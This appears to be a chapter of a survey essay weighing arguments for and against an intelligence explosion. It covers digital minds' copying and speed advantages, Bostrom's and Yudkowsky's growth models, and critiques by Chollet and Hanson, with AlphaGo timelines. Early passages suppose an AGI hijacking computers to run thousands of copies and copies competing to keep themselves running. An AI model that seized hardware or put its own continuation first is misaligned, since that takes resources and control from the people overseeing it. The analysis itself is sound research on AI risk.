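A digital mind could make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, alter each one slightly, test them all to find out which changes help, and delete the failures. Brain surgeons can't do anything like this. But the tests use computing power, and some faults take a long time to appear.

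Sotala acknowledged that improving a mind could be slow and difficult if intelligence is a "swiss army knife" of special tricks with no compact theory behind it. He imagined an AGI that might read its own design documents. Neural networks have no such documents for most of their abilities, because training sets their internal numbers and nobody writes down what the numbers mean.

### Copies that work together

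Copying a digital mind takes very little time, and the only real cost is the hardware to run the copy. By contrast, raising an American child to eighteen costs more than $200,000, and people typically need two or three decades before they can do productive work. Muehlhauser and Salamon expected digital minds to be copied until they filled the available machines. Sotala estimated that one mind could run 12,000 copies on stolen hardware, assuming that it hijacked no more computers than the best criminals of the day, that personal computers had become a hundred times as powerful, and that a mind needed $10^{13}$ operations a second. A mind that could earn money would not need to steal hardware, since each extra copy would pay for itself as long as it earned more than its hardware cost.

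Large human groups often fail to achieve even shared goals, because each member can leave the work to the others. Copies that shared a goal and had no self-interest would not have this problem. Bostrom called such a group a "copy clan". However, the philosopher John Danaher (2013), in a review of Sotala's article for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, thought that some self-interest might be useful to any superintelligent machine, and noted that even ants do not co-operate perfectly. Identical copies may also have different goals. If a mind wants above all to keep itself running, its copy will want above all to keep the copy running, and the two may compete for the same computer.

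Sotala traced many human misunderstandings to people attaching different concepts to the same words, a problem that copies of the same mind should have less often. Copies could also exchange information far faster than people can by speaking. In Bostrom's example, a billion copies of a program pool their memories every hour, so that each one knows what all the others have just learned. This requires all the copies to store memories in a common format, which he did not expect of the first uploads. A less demanding option is for one mind to learn a skill and pass it to the others as a self-contained module, which works only if skills can be separated from the rest of the mind.

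The human handicaps are mostly errors of reasoning. When people are asked how much a company will grow in five years, they tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has been growing, and overlook reasons the growth might stop. They also believe what suits their allies and expect other minds to resemble their own. Sotala thought that an AGI might never have these biases. This looked more plausible when people pictured programmers writing an AGI from scratch. A system that learns from human writing may well pick up human errors. Removing biases would also help only so much, because a mind that reasons perfectly still has to find out the facts.

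### Which advantages multiply

A list of a dozen advantages can make the case look stronger than it is, because the advantages are not independent. Speed and number of copies multiply, so a thousand copies at ten times human speed get ten thousand hours of thinking time for every hour on the clock. But both use the same supply of chips. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's view that hardware cost at first rises roughly in proportion to a mind's speed. On that assumption, an owner with enough hardware for ten thousand copies at human speed could instead run a thousand at ten times human speed, but not ten thousand at ten times.

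The advantages of memory and shared learning overlap. A copy that can look up whatever the others have learned gains less from holding everything in its own memory, though sharing is of little use if it has no room for what they send. Copying a whole mind also copies its skills, so skill transfer matters only between minds that have already diverged.

Good co-operation and clear communication do little for a mind working alone, but they matter more as a group grows, because they reduce misunderstanding and duplicated effort. An editable design helps only once someone finds a change worth making, so it serves only the research route, while speed, copies and shared learning serve both routes.

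A thousand copies of an AGI that matches a human *expert* (a higher standard than the typical human), each running ten times as fast as a person, would do the work of ten thousand experts if working as a group caused no losses. Research rarely scales like that, and Trammell (2026) explains why in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Doubling everything that goes into making goods at least doubles the goods, but two research teams may make the same discovery, and a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing.

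Suppose, then, that a group's output grows as the number of members $N$ raised to some power $a$ below 1, and in proportion to their speed $s$:

$$\text{output} = s \cdot N^{a}$$

If $a$ is 0.5, so that output grows as the square root of group size, the thousand copies produce $10 \times 1000^{0.5}$, or about 316 times as much as one human expert. If $a$ is 0.3, they produce about 79 times as much. Both exponents are illustrative. The right value is hard to observe because science has grown and become harder at the same time. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and guessed that the number of scientists had grown about as much, which would put the exponent near zero. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. One of them, a physicist,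 had published a simple experiment on graphene and found that every later experiment had to be far more complicated.

With a fixed supply of chips, extra speed is also more valuable than extra copies, because copies working as a group lose some of their combined output. The table compares four ways to use hardware that could run ten thousand copies at human speed, assuming that running a copy ten times faster takes ten times as much hardware, and so on in proportion.

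| Copies | Speed | Output in single experts, $a = 0.5$ | Output in single experts, $a = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1× | 100 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 10× | 316 | 79 |
| 100 | 100× | 1,000 | 398 |
| 1 | 10,000× | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The last row is unrealistic, because the cost of speed rises steeply as hardware nears its limits, and a group can include people who know different things. Still, anyone with a choice would want fewer, faster copies.

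The thousand fast copies compare better with a large human organisation than 316 or 79 might suggest, because people also lose output when they work in groups, and the bigger group loses a larger share. If the same exponent applies to people, matching the copies would take 100,000 human experts at 0.5, and about 2.2 million at 0.3. Counting these losses also makes the DeepMind bar for superintelligence easier to reach. To clear it in one year, a thousand copies would need to run at about 45 times human speed at an exponent of 0.5, or 25 times at 0.3, rather than two hundred times. However, if copies of one mind tend to have the same ideas, their exponent may be lower than that of a varied group of people, and some of this gain would disappear.

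### Waiting for the world

None of these figures allow for work that can't be hurried. In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much a program gains from extra processors when only part of it can use them. Sotala gives the formula. If a fraction $f$ of the job can be speeded up by a factor of $n$, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose one expert working on a project would spend a tenth of the time on physical tests, such as growing cells or casting a new alloy, and that thinking faster doesn't shorten them. Then $f$ is 0.9. With 316 experts' worth of output on the rest, the project finishes 9.7 times as fast, and with 79 experts' worth it finishes 9 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinkers couldn't finish it more than 10 times as fast. Which exponent is right and how many more chips the owner buys therefore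 make little difference to the project's speed.

Amdahl's law limits how quickly a group can finish a given job, but not how much it can take on. John Gustafson observed in 1988 that people with more processors usually tackle bigger problems, in which the part that can run in parallel is larger. A reader of Sotala's draft, *Relative advantages of uploads, artificial general intelligences, and other digital minds*, gave the example that a thousand processors may be no better than two or three for processing a kilobyte of data, but that a petabyte provides enough work for all of them. Similarly, a thousand fast experts waiting for one test could design other tests or start other projects, if there are enough laboratories. They might also find ways to reduce the testing they need. If better planning halved the time spent waiting, the limit on their speedup would rise from tenfold to twentyfold.

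Jones (2025) has since built an economic model on similar lines in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. The model makes AI's effect on a field depend on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Waiting must take up a much larger share of research time in drug development than in mathematics, so a single figure for how much digital minds speed up "research" is not very informative.

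### Whether many fast experts can do what no expert can

The example so far concerns only the amount of work. Superintelligence also seems to require work that humans can't do at all, and whether digital advantages make that possible depends on the kind of problem.

Thousands of people can build a space shuttle, which no individual could, because different engineers can design and check its parts separately. Bostrom expected collective superintelligence to be weakest on problems where every step depends on the others, so that nobody can check one alone, or where the solution requires a concept too complicated for any member of the group. He noted that one writer produced *In Search of Lost Time* and that an office full of mediocre writers probably couldn't. Nobody thinks a large enough herd of elephants would discover calculus, and if quality superintelligence is to humans as humans are to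 other animals, adding more people may not substitute for it either.

Running many copies of one mind may also add less than recruiting many people. Bostrom imagined MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. But this depends on people being different from one another. A million copies of a competent physicist would not include an Einstein, and copies checking each other's work would share any blind spots the original had. Training the copies in different subjects would help, though perhaps not as much as starting with different minds.

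*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D (2026)* describes a related limit in the AI agents of March 2026. They could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work, but running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth. The paper compares an agent to a robot that picks apples more cheaply than a person but can reach only the low branches. If a second robot of the same height follows it, most of the apples within reach are already gone.

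The history of science is the strongest reason to think that experts can get past such limits. Human brains have changed little in thousands of years, yet each generation has solved problems that the last could not, because it inherited better concepts and instruments, the equivalent of ladders in the apple model. Bostrom observed that modern humanity's collective intelligence already approaches superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, because the population is at least a thousand times larger and has inventions such as writing. An expert-level AGI could presumably build on its own results in the same way. An AGI running at ten times human speed could also fit forty years of study into four, and become an expert in several fields that few people have time to combine.

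Copies of an expert would probably do many things that no expert can do in a lifetime, and some that no existing organisation can do in a decade. But they might still be unable to solve some problems that a better kind of mind could solve.

Sotala considered the objection that AGI would only give organisations more of the kind of power they already have, rather than bring a qualitative change. The AI researcher Joscha Bach had argued that companies, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual. Sotala replied that organisations can add people but can't make them think faster or give them new mental modules. Sotala added that organisations become less efficient as they grow, and that small interest groups can divert them from their original goals. The point about speed is the strongest, because the worked example suggests that speed is a bigger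 advantage than numbers. The point about interest groups depends on the perfect co-operation that Danaher doubted.

### Whether the advantages are decisive

Danaher asked what these lists of advantages were meant to prove. He used the name "Decisive Advantage Thesis" for the claim that future AIs will have decisive advantages over humans. He found this claim in Good's argument, because a machine that is better than humans at designing machines must be better at whatever abilities design requires. Besides his doubts about co-operation, he had doubts about parallel hardware, since some of the operations behind intelligence may not divide into parallel tasks.

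He concluded that Sotala's list makes a "reasonably powerful case" for the thesis but is not enough by itself to support an intelligence explosion. That also requires showing that the advantages are "of the right kind", meaning that they could lead to recursive improvement. This criticism is fair, because a mind might have a perfect memory, never tire and think a thousand times as fast as a person without knowing how to build a better mind.

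The best reply is that these advantages help with AI research itself. Researchers do it on computers, they can divide much of it among many people, and a test often shows within hours or days whether a change has worked. By assumption, an expert-level AGI can do this research, so running the AGI faster and in more copies produces more research. The AGI doesn't need a special talent for self-improvement, and the direct route to superintelligence doesn't need a feedback loop.

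The reply shows only that research *effort* would rise. Experiments that need scarce chips may be AI research's equivalent of the physical test, and better designs may be very hard to find.

### Bostrom's equation

In Bostrom's own terms, his ratio of effort to difficulty is

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the design effort put into improving an AI, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving the AI. The effort can come from the AI itself, the project that built it or the rest of the world. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the AI contributes more than the other two combined, and he expected strong feedback from then on.

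*Superintelligence 6* shows how far an ordinary company is from that point. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its labour, so its next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. Google would have to produce most of what its own engineers depend on before this feedback loop sped up its work much.

After the crossover, everything depends on what happens to recalcitrance as intelligence $I$ rises. If it stays constant, and the AI puts all its intelligence into improving itself, growth is exponential. Bostrom also worked through a case in which recalcitrance falls in proportion as intelligence rises. Constant outside effort $c$ then doubles the system's ability every eighteen months, much like Moore's law. At the crossover the AI's own effort equals the outside effort, and from then on

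$$\frac{dI}{dt} = (c + I)\,I$$

The next doubling takes seven and a half months. Ability rises a thousandfold within about eighteen months of the crossover, and the equation then gives an infinite value.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) removes the explosion by assuming instead that recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, as it might if the easiest improvements come first. The extra effort and the extra difficulty then roughly cancel, and intelligence grows by a steady amount each year. If it grew by one human's worth every eighteen months, an AI would need about 150 years to get from human level to a hundred times human level. Benthall's claim that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance is not quite right. Bostrom allowed for a slight or moderate rise and argued that effort could grow quickly enough to outweigh it, though neither of his worked cases includes such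 a rise.

The equation can't show which assumption is correct. Benthall complained that Bostrom gave no units for any of its terms, and Bostrom himself said it would be only qualitative until someone supplied them. Optimisation power is hard to measure because the effort is weighted by quality. We can count researchers and hours, but to work out how many average researchers equal one brilliant researcher or one fast AGI, we would need to know how much each contributes to progress, which is a large part of what the equation is supposed to predict.

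Recalcitrance is harder to measure, since it can only be calculated by dividing effort by the progress it produced. That can be done for past research, but the result doesn't guarantee anything about the next stage. It also depends on the scale used to measure progress, as Chalmers's argument did. On a logarithmic scale, Bostrom's exponential curve becomes a straight line, and recalcitrance that was constant now rises.

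*Superintelligence 6* includes a small test of whether more effort brings faster progress. It compares government funding for renewable energy in rich countries, which rose steeply around the start of the 1980s after an oil crisis, with several measures of how well the technologies performed. There was surprisingly little relationship, and some of the performance curves were almost straight. This is one hastily chosen example, and research can take many years to produce results. But it is a reason not to assume that a surge of interest in a human-level AI would produce a matching surge in its intelligence.

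Bostrom had more specific reasons to think that recalcitrance might be low around human level. When the software works, there may already be enough computers to run many copies at great speed, which he and Sotala both called a hardware overhang. There may also be a content overhang: an AI with the understanding of a ten-year-old and a computer's reading speed could read the Library of Congress in a few weeks. *Superintelligence 6* asked why an AI that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet on its way to human level, and why its developers would have left cheap and helpful hardware unused. Language models have so far supported the objection about reading, since they take in much of the internet's text during training.

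Using up these overhangs early would make a sudden jump at human level less likely, but would not make the resulting AGI weaker. An AGI that had already read everything would start with far more knowledge than any person. Later gains would come from the advantages that grow with the supply of chips, and from any better designs the copies could find.

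## 2013–2018: the case that intelligence is hard to improve

A year before Bostrom published his equation, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to work out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* what evidence could settle the same question. He treated thinking as something a mind can invest. An AI can put effort into getting more computing power, running faster or improving its own algorithms, and if this succeeds, it has more effort to put into the next round. He called the key quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment.

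To explain how the size of the return matters, he compared it to $k$, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium leads to. The reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, $k$ was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same $k$ on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The delay before a return arrives therefore matters as much as its size. An AI that rewrites its own code might benefit within hours, while one that needs a new chip factory would wait years.

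Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", $k$ is below 1. Suppose that the return on an amount of work is only its logarithm. A million units of work then yield 6 units (in base ten), and adding those 6 to the original million raises the next return to about 6.000003.
- In an "intelligence combustion", $k$ is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy. AIs gradually take over more of the work, and growth speeds up without any one AI pulling far ahead.
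- In an "intelligence explosion", $k$ is well above 1 and the returns come quickly.

He expected the third, mainly because of how human brains evolved.

### Evidence from human evolution

Natural selection improved our ancestors' brains from outside, under what Yudkowsky took to be fairly steady pressure. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and only about 1.8 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. If minds became steeply harder to improve as they got better, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. If steady outside pressure could produce steady gains, a mind working to improve itself should improve faster and faster.

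These intervals are weak evidence by themselves, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, because nobody knows how much brains improved in each. He had two better arguments, one of which concerns energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation had let it do the same work on 19%. If additional thinking had little benefit, brains would have shrunk and the body would have used the energy elsewhere. But human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable, at least for survival and reproduction. The fourfold increase also counts against the view that each step up in intelligence needs ten times the hardware.

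The other argument is about how mutations spread. A mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction $s$ has a probability of about $2s$ of spreading through a population of size $N$, which takes about

$$\frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

generations. With a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time 875 generations. If the advantage were ten times smaller, the chance would be 0.6% and the time about 8,750 generations. Had the benefit of each improvement fallen off steeply, brain evolution would have nearly stopped.

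This arithmetic measures fitness rather than intelligence, though. People compete largely with other people, so someone slightly better at persuading or outwitting rivals might have many more children without being much better at solving problems. Yudkowsky accepted that sexual selection could inflate the rewards in this way and that his estimate should be lower as a result. He may not have lowered it enough, since human brains probably evolved in large part for social competition.

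Culture is another possible explanation for the gap between humans and chimpanzees. In a 2011 post, Hanson argued that humans dominated because they accumulated insights through culture. He thought culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and that language, free hands and wide travel took humans past that threshold. On this view, a modest change in the brain could have produced an enormous gain that nobody can repeat. Yudkowsky replied that humans have probably crossed some thresholds, but that a species this young is unlikely to be 99% of the way across all of them. For example, people still can't transfer a skill directly from one head to another. He admitted that historical growth records can hardly confirm or refute a one-time gain.

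If Hanson is right about culture, there is weaker evidence that better brains would make AIs powerful, but stronger evidence that shared learning would. AIs that exchange what they know would have more of what made humans powerful. How much they would gain is unclear because, as Yudkowsky himself pointed out, going from no sharing to a little might matter far more than going from a little to nearly perfect sharing.

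The evidence from evolution is also subject to a selection effect. On planets where intelligence never evolved, nobody is around to notice, so its evolution on Earth could have been a fluke. Yudkowsky compared this to a crowd of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks that usually take much longer. The few who succeed will tend to have opened the locks at roughly even intervals, even if some locks are much harder than others. By the same reasoning, any very improbable steps towards intelligence should be spread across Earth's history, so one is unlikely to have occurred in the few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans.

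Natural selection seems to have met no great barrier between apes and humans, but it is much less clear whether there is one above humans. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, and Yudkowsky inferred that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolution. He also thought that engineers could reach designs that evolution can't. For example, evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because the intermediate stages are useless, while an engineer can plan the whole thing. He knew of no reason for the difficulty to jump just above human level. It is sensible to assume by default that it doesn't, but the lack of a known reason is not evidence that there is no barrier.

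### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Human research has left a better record than human evolution. In 1998, Hanson had asked for figures on how hardware progress compared with the number of people working on it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which first appeared as a working paper in 2017, supplied them. They started from a simple identity:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{effective number of researchers}$$

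Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If a field keeps growing at 5% a year while its research workforce doubles, its research productivity has halved.

Under Moore's law, the density of computer chips doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the annual fall in research productivity at about 6.8%, which halves it roughly every ten years. According to NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017), crop yields and medicine also need ever more research spending to keep improving. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern "everywhere we look", including in data from individual firms.

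One objection is that the study set a demanding standard by defining constant progress as a constant percentage increase. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had doubled in density about 25 times since the early 1970s, making them some 32 million times as dense, so it is not surprising that doubling them again takes more people than the first doubling did. If progress instead means the density added, the 25th doubling added almost 17 million times as much as the first, with about 18 times as many researchers, so productivity rose nearly a millionfold. Neither measure is wrong, but the relevant one for AI depends on how improvements in algorithms and chips turn into ability, which the study didn't try to measure.

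Even taken at face value, the chip figures can support either pessimism or optimism about AI. Pessimists can point out that if progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a workforce of the original size would now need about 36 years for each doubling, rather than two. By the same reasoning, an AI that reached the level of its human designers and then had to rely on a fixed amount of effort would soon slow down.

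The optimist points out that an 18-fold increase in effort over 25 doublings is only about 12% per doubling. If the researchers are AIs, each doubling of chip performance could double their number or their speed at no extra cost, which is far more than the 12% increase in effort that the next doubling requires. In terms of Yudkowsky's 1996 series, each doubling is 1.12 times as hard as the one before, well below the value of 2 at which difficulty cancels the gains in speed. Ten doublings would take about four and a half years instead of twenty.

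That calculation is too generous, because it assumes that chip factories speed up along with the researchers and that minds are no harder to improve than chips. But it shows why falling research productivity alone doesn't refute the research route. To do that, productivity would have to fall fast compared with the growth in research effort that each improvement makes possible. Economists later built this comparison into models of automated AI research.

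The figure of 18 may also overstate how much harder chip research became. In 2013, Yudkowsky had already written that science "scales ludicrously poorly" as scientists are added, and he mostly blamed human institutions. His favourite illustration was a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and the rest of the world. More than 50,000 people took part over the internet, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. They played far better than most of them could have played alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the other side's online discussion, which weakens the example considerably. If chip researchers also duplicated work and struggled to coordinate, the problems themselves became less than 18 times as hard.

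There is also a bias in the other direction, because chip designers today have software that nobody had in the early 1970s, which should let each researcher do more. If it still took 18 times as many researchers, the problems may have become *more* than 18 times as hard.

### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* that intelligence depends on its situation, that most human ability lies in culture and tools, and that self-improving systems make steady rather than explosive progress. Yudkowsky answered him point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for MIRI, the research institute he had founded.

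Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and thought that using it to set limits on AI was "not a promising sign". Most possible problems have no pattern to find, whereas the real world is full of patterns.

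Yudkowsky used coin tosses to show that one method can still be more general than another. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads, after $M$ heads and $N$ tails, as

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives about a 67% chance of heads. It can learn the bias of any coin, so it is more general than a rule that always answers 73%. But it cannot detect that a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, a pattern a person would spot quickly. Generality comes in degrees, and the theorem does not show that humans have the highest degree of it.

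Chollet's example of a human brain in an octopus's body is more persuasive. The brain might not survive more than a few days, because human brains develop with built-in expectations about hands, eyes and a mouth. Yudkowsky asked why it would matter if an AI took three days to learn to use such a body. Chollet had shown that a mind needs some experience of each new situation, but not that it needs much. For some tasks, such as running a company, the necessary experience might take years to collect however clever the mind is.

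Chollet also argued that if intelligence were so powerful, people with very high IQs would solve problems that had seemed unsolvable and take over the world. Aaronson responded by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains such influence, citing the sad story of the prodigy William James Sidis. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are all much alike, and that even von Neumann's was not twice the normal size, let alone a thousand times as fast. He added that the cleverest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets doesn't show that humans can't.

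That reply succeeds against the view that the best humans mark the upper limit of intelligence. Chollet's observation still partly applies to the first AGIs, which would be within the human range. A moderately cleverer AGI might be only moderately more useful, and speed and copying would probably matter more at that stage.

### Whether brains are the bottleneck

Chollet argued that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in language, books, computers and institutions. He pointed out that a person with great potential who was born 10,000 years ago never learned to read and knew perhaps 5,000 words. He concluded that civilisation may create a superhuman AI, but that this AI will be no more able than any individual human to create something better than itself. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", the ability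 to solve problems with the help of things like technology.

Chollet's premise is right, but his conclusion follows only for an AI working alone with roughly the abilities of one person. AGIs would inherit humanity's books and computers, and there could be hundreds of thousands of them. If ability comes from a large community with good tools, adding many fast workers to that community should help. Chollet did expect AIs to contribute to civilisation, but he thought they would not change its pace, because human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI.

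This is probably the most important disagreement between the two. MIRI's reply discusses a scenario in which AI researchers think a thousand times as fast but have only ordinary computers for their experiments. Yudkowsky guessed that progress might then be 50 times as fast, but that giving today's researchers processors a thousand times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of five at most. He had no data behind either number.

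In 2013 he had offered a better test, which is whether a field is short of researchers' time or of equipment. Most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that they are short of researchers' time. Astronomers schedule every minute on a large telescope, and doubling their thinking speed might only make them more frustrated. By this test, Chollet is wrong about most of science but may be less wrong about AI, because the chips in a large training run work through the night and researchers compete for them.

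### Whether self-improving systems speed up

Chollet pointed out that self-improving systems are common. Robots help make better robots, empires use their armies to conquer more land, and investors reinvest their profits. He claimed that bottlenecks and diminishing returns eventually limit such systems to linear or S-shaped progress. In his main example, science, he judged that physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, despite much greater effort.

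Some of Chollet's examples count against him. Reinvested profits grow exponentially, not linearly, and the world economy has also grown exponentially over long periods. Barak thought science had been accelerating too because it improves its own tools, as when computer simulations help physicists and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. Yudkowsky agreed with Chollet that recent scientific progress looked roughly linear, but blamed bureaucracy. Nobody has a unit for progress in physics, so it is hard to say who is right. Progress in chips can be measured, and it was exponential, but the effort behind it also grew rapidly.

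More importantly, these systems, like Engelbart's tools, did not change the minds doing the work. The record is good evidence that feedback loops often run into bottlenecks, but much weaker evidence about a loop that also improves the researchers.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a related argument in a 2013 post, reprinted as *My Superintelligence Skepticism*. He observed that even very intelligent people who spend their lives studying intelligence don't seem to get smarter, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. The same reply applies to the first point, because those people cannot edit their own brains. Growth almost certainly levels off somewhere, but unless it does so near human level, superintelligence could come first.

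### Hanson's objection that "betterness" is not one thing

Hanson doubted that intelligence is a single thing that can be improved. In his 2011 post *The Betterness Explosion*, he imagined someone who discovers a theory of how to make things better. This person uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and also to improve the theory, until everything gets better at an explosive rate. The story is absurd because "better" is only a label for success at many unrelated things. Hanson thought "intelligence" was much the same kind of label, for being good at many mental tasks. If each task relies on its own mixture of skills, an AI would have to improve thousands of parts separately.

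This fits Hanson's earlier view that progress comes mostly from many small insights. In a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), he compared brains to cities and ecosystems, whose overall plan matters less than having many good details.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common factor. Hanson replied that this could happen without any single source of intelligence. If most tasks use many of the same parts of the brain, a person whose parts are slightly better on average will do slightly better at nearly everything. The correlation is consistent with both views, so it gives little reason to prefer either.

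Chalmers's restated argument avoids part of the problem, since it needs only one self-amplifying capacity, such as skill at designing AI. An AI doesn't have to get better at cooking to become a better programmer. But AI design might consist of hundreds of separate skills, in which case Hanson's objection would still apply on a smaller scale. Researchers could find out by testing whether a single change to an AI's design or training improves its performance on many unrelated tasks. In 2011 there was hardly any evidence on this.

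Like his point about small insights, the objection counts mainly against a sudden leap by one team. In the same 2011 discussion, Hanson wrote that "future superintelligences will exist". He expected their abilities to come mainly from vast knowledge and computing power rather than a brilliant new architecture, which is quite close to the direct route.

### How much room there is above human experts

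Even if AIs can keep improving, the best human experts might already be near the limit of what is possible in some fields. Sotala considered this in a 2017 paper on how feasible it would be to develop artificial superintelligence rapidly. Drawing on research into expertise, he focused on two abilities: pattern recognition, which experts use to identify the kind of situation they face, and mental simulation, which they use to work out what would happen next. An AI could learn from far more examples than a person meets in a career, and simulate more possibilities in more detail. Sotala concluded that prediction has real limits, but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

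Better simulation helps more in some subjects than in others. Suppose small errors in a forecast double every day, as they might for a chaotic system like the weather. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times as accurately then extends the forecast by only ten days, and thinking faster doesn't extend it at all. In politics or business, an AI might similarly outperform every human forecaster and still be unable to predict more than a few years ahead. Mathematics and programming are different because a mind can check each step without waiting for events. Go is different too, because its rules are exact and a program can simulate future moves without error. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players after three days of playing against itself.

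## 2016–2022: game-playing programs and scaling laws as evidence

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo Zero after its earlier programs had beaten top human Go players. Those programs first learned from human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it played 4.9 million games in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months and defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

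DeepMind then trained a larger version for 40 days and compared it with its predecessors on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points gives a player about a 75% chance of winning. (TPUs are Google's own AI chips.)

| Program | Elo rating | Chips used in play | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 176 GPUs | Beat the European champion, October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 |
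| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | Beat top professionals 60–0, January 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, 2017 |

The AlphaGo programs' ratings rose by about 2,000 points in two years, passing the best humans without any visible pause. AlphaGo Zero played on a twelfth as many TPUs as AlphaGo Lee, so extra hardware during play can't explain its lead. In DeepMind's tests, two changes to the neural network's structure each added roughly 600 points. This fits Yudkowsky's view that a few insights can matter a great deal, though the insights came from human researchers, who borrowed one of them from image recognition.

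Learning from people may even have held the earlier programs back. DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to imitate human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did (54% against 49%), but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used 5,000 TPUs to generate its practice games. AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training, the shogi champion Elmo in under two hours, and AlphaGo Lee at Go after eight hours. The Go timings are less certain, since the 2017 paper gives 34 hours for the full training run and VentureBeat, reporting on the final version, gives 13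 days.

The speed of AlphaZero's training was more remarkable than its margin over Stockfish. In a later match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest, according to Scientific American. That is a lead of only about 50 Elo points, partly because strong chess players draw so often.

### Half a century or four hours

AlphaZero went from random moves to beyond every human chess player in under four hours, while computer chess as a whole took about half a century. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first beginner-level program, rated about 800, to 1957. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but no program had a higher rating than the best human until 2006.

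Even the upper part of the human range took chess programs a long time to cross. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the best program on a home computer in 1984 had a rating of 1,631, a little above an average player, and programs had passed the best humans by 2005. Good had guessed that once a machine could match an ordinary person, a small extra cost would take it past Newton. In chess, that improvement took two decades of programming and processors with clocks 300 times as fast.

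Progress in computer chess did not slow at the top of the human range. From 1957 to 2006 the best program gained about 43 Elo points a year. From 2006 to 2020 it gained about 47 a year and reached 3,558, against a human record of 2,882. The comparison is rough, because the 1957 figure comes from a graph with no stated source and modern programs get their ratings largely by playing one another. But a barrier near human level should have changed the rate much more.

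The four hours is the length of one training run on thousands of chips, using an algorithm that researchers had already developed. A single chip would have needed more than two years. The half-century, by contrast, is how long people took to find good methods and build fast computers. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts the equivalent period for Go at more than 30 years.

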